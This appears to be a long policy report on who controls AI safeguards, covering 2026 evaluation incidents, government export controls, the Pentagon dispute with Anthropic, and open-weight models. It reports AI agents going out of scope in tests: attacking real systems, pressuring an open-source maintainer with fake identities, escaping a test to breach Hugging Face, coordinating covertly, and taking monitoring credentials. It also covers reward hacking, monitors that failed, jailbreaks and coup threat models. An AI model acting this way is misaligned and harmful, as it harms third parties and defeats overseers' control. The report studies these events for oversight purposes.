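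The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also probed Fable 5's classifiers, tested OpenAI's Astra models with their cyber safeguards off on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike an easier network AISI used in April, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of model use. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time with its cyber safeguards also off, so the gap between the models reflects their ability rather than their safeguards.

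AISI considers these results support for OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its threshold for "Critical" hacking ability. A model meets that threshold if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI's results did not settle the rating alone, since OpenAI had already announced it for GPT-6.2 Astra when AISI published them.

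Irregular, a security company that also tests OpenAI's models, was more reserved about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities, but that the abilities observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Zero Energy was hardened, but nobody was defending it during the test, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI's result is therefore good evidence that the models can break into a carefully configured network, but weaker evidence that they could break into one with security staff on duty.

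Evaluators depend on developers for this kind of access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill. Developers let AISI disable their cyber classifiers because they treat it as a trusted testing partner. A developer could withdraw that permission after an embarrassing result, which gives it some power over AISI.

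### Three tests that reached real targets

AISI's incident began on 25 July, while its staff were comparing an older simulated network with a new one. They did 122 runs with seven models across the two networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

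Irregular meant to isolate its tests from the internet but misconfigured the environment, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents across seven runs. The paper does not name the partner that built the tests, but the trade publication Forkast identified that partner as Irregular.

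During OpenAI's internal tests, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

| | AISI | Irregular | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran without safeguards | AISI, with the developers' permission | Irregular and the developers it worked with | OpenAI |
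| Internet access | Open on purpose | Open by mistake | Closed, but the agents got out |
| What revealed the conduct | A security alert | Later investigation, including searches of old transcripts | An internal alert, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in |
| Longest known delay | Three days | About seven months | About a week from the height of the attack, after warnings in May and June |

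AISI describes removing safeguards as common practice in evaluations of leading models, and Anthropic calls it standard for cybersecurity tests. The approvals relied on an old estimate of the risk. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

With the classifiers off, little protected the public from the agents. AISI's virtual machines separated the agents from its other internal systems but did not protect anyone else on the internet. Irregular relied on isolation that was not in place. The models were also told in their prompts that they had no internet access, which may have made it easier for them to treat a real company as part of the exercise. In one of Irregular's tests of an OpenAI model, the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain.

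On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, but the agents had begun acting out of scope three days earlier. AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

OpenAI had more warning but did less in response. In May, an internal team saw agents using the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents moving through the network, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The staff needed a clear rule about when to halt a test. Another detector would not have helped much, because the existing one had worked. The agents also obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, so they might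 have been able to reach the system that the alerts depended on.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It found evidence implicating its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. The commercial models whose refusals hampered Hugging Face's investigators included Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026). The attacking models were therefore running with fewer safeguards than the models the defenders tried first.

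The other notices were also uneven. OpenAI learned about the AISI incident on 3 August, six days after the alert and one day before AISI published its report (OpenAI, 2026). AISI told GitHub, the software platform its agents had used, before publishing. Irregular notified OpenAI of its incident on 29 July. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a fourth from January. Anthropic found that one in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

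### Did the missing classifiers cause the attacks?

AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers for the whole exercise, so their absence can't explain why only some models went out of scope.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

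Mythos 5 went out of scope in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. These percentages are poor predictors of how often it would happen again, because most of the actions came from one long line of activity by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions it had left behind. The GPT-5.6 Sol run also used something that another developer's agent had left in public.

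The other five models may have avoided trouble partly because AISI ran each of them so few times. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI's researchers later put seven models into a simulation of the incident. They took a summary of the Mythos 5 agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person, and had each model continue from there. Six of the seven often went ahead with the attack, although they said when asked separately that it would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, showed more awareness that it might be under test, which may partly explain its restraint. Because every model joined an attack that Mythos 5 had already planned, the experiment is better evidence that models are willing to continue an attack than that they are willing to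 start one.

In the same experiment, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample that had 16 edits pointing to a real person on the real internet. When the researchers also added an explicit order not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. AISI had not told its agents in July how they could use the internet, and a clear prohibition might well have prevented much of the conduct. But a 12% failure rate is far too high for an instruction to be the only safeguard.

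Faulty tasks partly explain why agents went out of scope. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not finish without doing so, but in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went out of scope. At OpenAI, agents used an improvised message board to discuss their tasks, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the hardest 22%. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for reaching an answer by a method the company had not intended, which could have made them more likely to use such methods.

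On 30 July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September, after further investigation, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had also been reckless. In a later test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Training therefore made a large difference, though 30% is still high.

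Anthropic also tested whether its current safeguards would have caught the first three incidents. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that check an agent's actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. New monitors that can stop an agent as it works also caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it classed the targets as simulated on the basis of that reasoning.

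The result for Fable 5's classifiers is less impressive than it sounds, because they block exploit writing and other stages of an attack regardless of who owns the target, and the whole exercise was an attack. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so the classifiers would probably have stopped it long before the agent reached an outsider, and the evaluator would have learned little about the model's ability. An evaluator who has to test without the classifiers needs a safeguard that can distinguish permitted targets from all others. Network limits do this directly, and Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have occurred if the tests had been isolated as intended.

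Anthropic's tests do not cover the OpenAI research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents ran without the type of safeguards it uses for public products, but this alone does not show that those safeguards would have stopped them.

AISI stressed that the configurations it tested are not commercially available. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that approved partners use Mythos 5 without Fable 5's classifiers. A penetration tester who gives such a model a hard task, broad internet access and a vague scope would recreate several of the conditions in AISI's test. Vetting customers offers little protection against this, because an honest customer can still lose control of the agent.

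### How the approvals changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By the time of its incident report in August, it had searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar conduct. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. By then it had tightened internet access, added monitoring during tests and reconsidered how it designs evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, whereas cyber tests used to have it by default. AISI also promised extra checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route.

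AISI continued to switch classifiers off. The Astra tests on Zero Energy used the same kind of reduced-safeguard configuration, with AISI's new protections around it. This fits the principle that AISI (2026) set out in October, that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. People still build these environments, and the setup error in Zero Energy shows that they still make mistakes.

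OpenAI said in August that it would review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review would also cover each test's scope, the handling of credentials, monitoring, the conditions for stopping and the rules for notifying others. OpenAI did not specify who at the company would approve requests. For its own research, it has since begun monitoring everything an agent does during a task, including its written reasoning, and it now requires models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them internally.

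Anthropic paused all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before running an unreleased model without cyber safeguards. It has also added a test in which a misconfigured task has no permitted solution, because none of its earlier tests had combined that problem with mixed signals about whether the environment was real. Irregular paused the affected evaluations, added safeguards to the environment and began a white paper on containment.

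These organisations also invited outsiders to check their accounts, on different terms. Anthropic gave METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, initially for eight weeks. AISI said it intended to commission a METR review as well. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, about 1,300 agent transcripts with the models' full reasoning, but asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis explains how the agents organised the attack. It does not cover the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue or the week in which OpenAI failed to notice what had happened, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the management failures.

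### When an insider holds the switch

The testers in these incidents had permission to remove the safeguards. An insider might remove them without permission, or have so much authority that nobody can refuse the request.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, described an unauthorised change in May 2025. Early on 14 May, somebody altered the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. The new instruction directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. According to xAI, the change violated its policies, and whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process for prompts. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot's answers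 around the clock.

The person had added an instruction, but an insider could delete a safety instruction the same way. xAI already had a rule that separated writing a change from approving it. The rule failed because the software permissions still let one person deploy a change alone.

Users spotted the Grok change quickly because the answers were so strange. They would be much slower to spot a missing refusal, since only people who asked for prohibited material would see the difference, and those people would have little reason to report it. Publishing the prompt helps users detect a missing refusal only if the published text matches what the model receives. Users also can't tell from the prompt whether somebody has turned off a classifier.

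In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar write about more senior insiders. They start from the fact that anyone who seizes power has needed many people to cooperate, and that the attempt fails if enough soldiers and officials refuse. If AI systems could do the work of those soldiers and officials, a leader who controlled the systems would need far fewer people to agree.

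Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. Institutions could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to their leader. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that others trust. Or a small group could have exclusive access to abilities useful for seizing power, such as advanced hacking or strategic planning.

The ability to remove safeguards matters most when a few people have exclusive access to the unrestricted model. A model that refuses to help with an illegal seizure of power provides some of the resistance that reluctant officials once did. A company's leaders could remove that obstacle if they could order a version for their own use with no refusals or monitoring. Proposed protections include rules that bind a developer's own leadership, audits for hidden loyalties, and oversight of the most capable systems by several parties.

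The argument describes a future risk, and it depends on AI replacing a large share of the people a coup requires. The Hugging Face incident supports one part of it, because it showed that a large number of agents could work towards a shared aim inside a leading developer while staff failed to grasp what they were doing. METR and Redwood found that 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board inside OpenAI's systems. No person had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the incident was not an insider plot. A leader who wanted to hide such work could also order the monitoring switched off.

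Banning unrestricted models would also end tests like AISI's, which need them. A developer could instead require two people to approve each reduced-safeguard configuration, limit it to a stated task and period, and log its use. These rules would have made the change at xAI harder if the software enforced the second approval. They would do much less to restrain a chief executive unless at least one approver and a copy of the log were outside the chief executive's control.

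## Can a government decide which safeguards stay on?

A government is one of the few outsiders that can overrule a developer's leaders. It can press them to add or remove safeguards, or order them to shut down a model. In 2026 the Trump administration pushed Anthropic to strengthen the safeguards on Fable 5 and to drop its limits on military uses of Claude. Two members of Congress also proposed a law that would let a cabinet secretary order a shutdown.

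### How export controls led to a new classifier

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), it set up a framework for federal officials to spend up to 30 days examining the most advanced models for national security risks before release. Developers could choose whether to take part. Officials were still working out the details ten days later, when the government used a much blunter power against Anthropic.

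| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration has approved |
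| 30 June | The department lifts its controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |

Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Commerce Department imposed them after the government learned of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order covered foreign nationals both abroad and inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It took effect at once, and Anthropic suspended access for all users because it could not check their nationality.

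Restricting access by nationality was a poor match for the danger, because an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal, and honest customers abroad lost a product they had paid for. But the order gave the government leverage. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns.

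Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it has fewer safeguards. In a letter dated 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" and allowed Anthropic to release it to "certain trusted partners". These included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). This sequence makes sense if the government cared mainly about who could use each model, since it could approve a list of Mythos customers, but anybody could sign up for Fable 5.

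Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier, which nearly always blocks the Amazon technique. Anthropic says that in the few remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The settlement also meant more false positives for ordinary programmers.

The government's gain may have been short-lived. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in software, and that was most of what the jailbreak had unlocked.

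### Were the June controls justified?

Anthropic's best evidence against the controls came from running the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an exploit. If these results are right, keeping Fable 5 offline did not deny attackers any capability shown in the report.

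Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for the AI security company Corridor, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action. He cited no survey, but his view is consistent with Anthropic's tests.

The administration said it feared that hostile actors could get past the safeguards. This argument is stronger when applied to future jailbreaks than to the one Amazon found. Someone who got past all of Fable 5's classifiers could reach abilities that Anthropic considered too risky to offer the public. Amazon's researchers had found a gap within three days of the launch, and officials couldn't know how much further the next group would get. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said Anthropic's own warnings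 in April had alarmed Washington and that there was "some truth" to them.

But the government did not publish a technical case, and Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received no detailed written support for the order. According to Anthropic's later account, researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation praised both the old and the new safeguards, which makes the department's position harder to defend. A few days' pause to investigate was defensible, but keeping Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks over abilities that the public could get from other models is much harder to justify.

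Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the order. It said no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so banning models over any jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". As an alternative, it began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates jailbreaks by how much they let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use and how easily others could find them. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work.

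A shared scale would give officials a better reason to act than the mere existence of a jailbreak. But the companies drafting it would be judging their own products. Anthropic has promised to give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, which would let officials check the scores for themselves.

### Government-approved customers

The administration asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol but did not impose an export ban. OpenAI agreed to release the model only to customers the government had approved, about 20 at first. OpenAI had judged that Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold, so the government was asking for more caution than the company's rules required.

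The government thus took over a choice that developers make in their own trusted access programmes. OpenAI said the arrangement should not "become the long-term default" and expected to widen access within weeks. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but Anthropic's shutdown two weeks earlier had shown the consequences it might face.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that the administration was choosing customers company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." The executive order provided an unfinished framework, and a rejected customer could not learn from it which test they had failed. OpenAI did not name the customers, so outsiders could not check whether the government had chosen them for their security work or for some other reason.

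### The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits

Anthropic faced the opposite demand in its dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

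These two limits were only contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its policy. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

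A government can delete a contract term by agreement, but it may need the developer's help to remove other safeguards. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the CDC to make the model usable for those tasks.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" if it wanted Claude on a new military AI platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address.

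Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers that would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

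Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

Hegseth's argument about democratic control has some force. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a supplier's private rules are a poor substitute for laws on surveillance. But Anthropic was not stopping the Pentagon from buying another model, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The dispute went beyond a disagreement between buyer and seller when the government punished the company across the rest of its business.

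### Did Anthropic have a remote off switch?

The Pentagon justified the label mainly by saying that Anthropic might interfere with military operations. In a court filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, it warned that Anthropic could "disable its technology or preemptively alter the behavior of its model" if it felt the military was crossing the company's red lines.

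Part of this fear came from an attempted compromise. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that the military could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Michael later described this as an "approval role" in operational decisions. A commander in combat would have good reason to object to having to call a company for permission.

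Anthropic replied in sworn statements that it cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems. The model does not change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before the Pentagon approves it. In an April filing reported by Axios, the company said it had no "kill switch" for such deployments.

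The government offered no evidence against this account and stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. It argued instead that the company could hide harmful behaviour in a future version. That risk is harder to dismiss, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But it applies to every supplier of such models, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than the others. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

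### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that this definition concerns covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not evidence of a plan to commit sabotage.

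She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The evidence included an email Michael sent the day after the Pentagon finalised the label, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic and admitted that no statute authorised it.

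The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the other way on 25 September. It voted two to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting, to uphold the Pentagon's separate decision under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

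The judges differed most over how much evidence the government needs to justify its distrust. Lin asked for a reason to believe that this company would sabotage its model. The Washington majority found it enough that the model was opaque and the supplier openly objected to some lawful uses.

Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Frazier (2026) criticises the Washington court in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words indicated a different kind of threat.

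For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Judge Lin rejected the wider ban, which covered use by other federal agencies and in contractors' unrelated business. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear its case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

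Neither court gave Anthropic a right to keep both its limits and the Pentagon's business. Lin said that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. A government that wants a safeguard removed can therefore look for a developer willing to sell a model without it.

### OpenAI's military agreement

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon after the talks with Anthropic collapsed. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He ran a competitor that had just lost the work, so his opinion is weak evidence about how effective the layer is. Lin's ruling mentions the memo but does not identify who operates the layer.

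Who controls the switch depends on who runs the safety layer. If OpenAI runs it on its own servers, OpenAI has a technical check on military use that Anthropic lacked. It could also block a request during an operation, which is close to what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic. If the Pentagon runs the layer, OpenAI depends on the Pentagon to leave it on.

### A law to stop a model

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models when the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

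Developers would also have to report certain events:

- at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage
- sabotage of a shutdown instruction
- a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring
- a loss of control over a model

The reporting duty has a serious gap because it applies only to events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face as an example of the danger, but OpenAI's agents began that attack during a test, so the company might not have had to report it. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, which may explain the gap. A secretary who learned of a similar attack only from the victim would not know which model to stop.

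A developer already has the required switch, in practice, for a model on its own servers. Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in June without any such law. But Anthropic has sworn that it cannot reach copies on classified military networks. Unless the law exempted those copies, the developer would need the kind of remote control the Pentagon feared, or the Pentagon would have to shut them down itself.

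The bill was still before Congress in August, when Lieu said he wanted to get it "across the finish line this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. According to the same article, the European Union gained powers in August to inspect models due for release there, restrict their access to its market and fine their providers.

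### Notice, reasons and appeal

The government gave Anthropic no real chance to answer its concerns before acting in either dispute.

| Government action | Chance to respond first | Reasons | How the company could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None; the order took effect at once | A general fear of jailbreaks, without detailed written support, according to Anthropic | Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department |
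| Approval of GPT-5.6 Sol's customers | OpenAI agreed to a request | Cybersecurity risk | OpenAI could refuse and risk a formal order |
| Supply chain label | None before Hegseth's public announcement | A four-page memo, which Anthropic saw only after it sued | A request to reconsider within 30 days, or a lawsuit |

The Pentagon dispute shows why a warning is useful. Michael assumed in his memo that Anthropic might be able to disable Claude during a battle. Lin concluded that the company could have easily corrected this misunderstanding if the Pentagon had asked. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules by letting Michael write the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Under those rules, the official in charge of intelligence, who had no stake in the contract, should have written it.

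Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. The court said the government must normally warn a company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing before applying such a label. In Anthropic's case, the same court's majority accepted the Pentagon's claim of urgency. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputes this in its petition for a rehearing, arguing that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

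Some emergencies, such as criminals using a jailbreak to attack hospitals, justify acting before exchanging letters with the developer. The government could still give the developer its evidence within a day or two, publish what it safely can, and let a judge review the order soon afterwards. The AI Kill Switch Act would at least make clear which official may order a shutdown. Whether it improves on the June controls depends largely on whether Congress adds disclosure and review duties like these.

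Customers need some protection too. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products lost access to it without warning on 12 June, although nobody had accused them of misuse. Greenberg Traurig advised such companies to find every tool that could call the model, including automated ones, and to prepare to block or reroute its requests.

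## Who can enforce safeguards once the weights are public?

Anthropic could carry out the June shutdown because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran only on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't control the copies people have downloaded. If a government had ordered Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai, to shut down GLM-5.2, Hugging Face's investigators could have kept using their copy.

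### What changes with a download

Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't see their requests. It also can't screen them or cut off access, as Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) points out. Users can also remove a model's trained refusals. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of doing so at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3.

The developer can't take the model back either. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which found "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". A developer that discovers a flaw can publish a safer version, but anyone can keep the old one. Anthropic, by contrast, dealt with the Amazon jailbreak within three weeks by adding a classifier for all users.

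The report's 2026 edition found that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development think tank. Tracing is harder because the only records of an attacker's prompts may be on the attacker's own computer.

### Control before release

A developer has full control of a model until it publishes the weights. Users can change the model after that, so the developer needs to know how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI tested this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. These versions still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level for biological risk. The test doesn't depend on any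 safeguard staying in place, but someone with better training methods might make the model more capable than OpenAI did.

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners took part in the tests, and Z.ai then published the weights (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

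The delay did not produce strong safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers had found similar weaknesses in earlier Chinese models.

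The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was one of those testers. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on 10 tasks that asked it to build exploits without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place, so it calls the results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

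In October the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI said it had reduced the hacking capabilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). An attacker would then have to restore a skill, which should be harder than removing a refusal. The model still seems useful for programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praises the company's frankness about the reduction but notes that outsiders could not check the company's figures until it released the weights, which it had promised to do by 4 November.

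### Licences, download sites and cloud hosts

A licence sets the conditions for using the weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets people modify the model without keeping its safeguards. A developer could write stricter terms, but to enforce them it would have to discover a breach, identify the user and go to court, usually without any record of what the user did. Strict terms would therefore mainly restrain established companies, which may have separate legal duties when they modify a model.

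The site that distributes the weights can require people to register first, or it can remove the files. Hugging Face already restricts some sensitive material, including a set of biology papers used by O'Brien and colleagues, which researchers must apply to download. These measures work only as long as nobody with access republishes the files elsewhere, so they probably come too late for a model that was once free to download.

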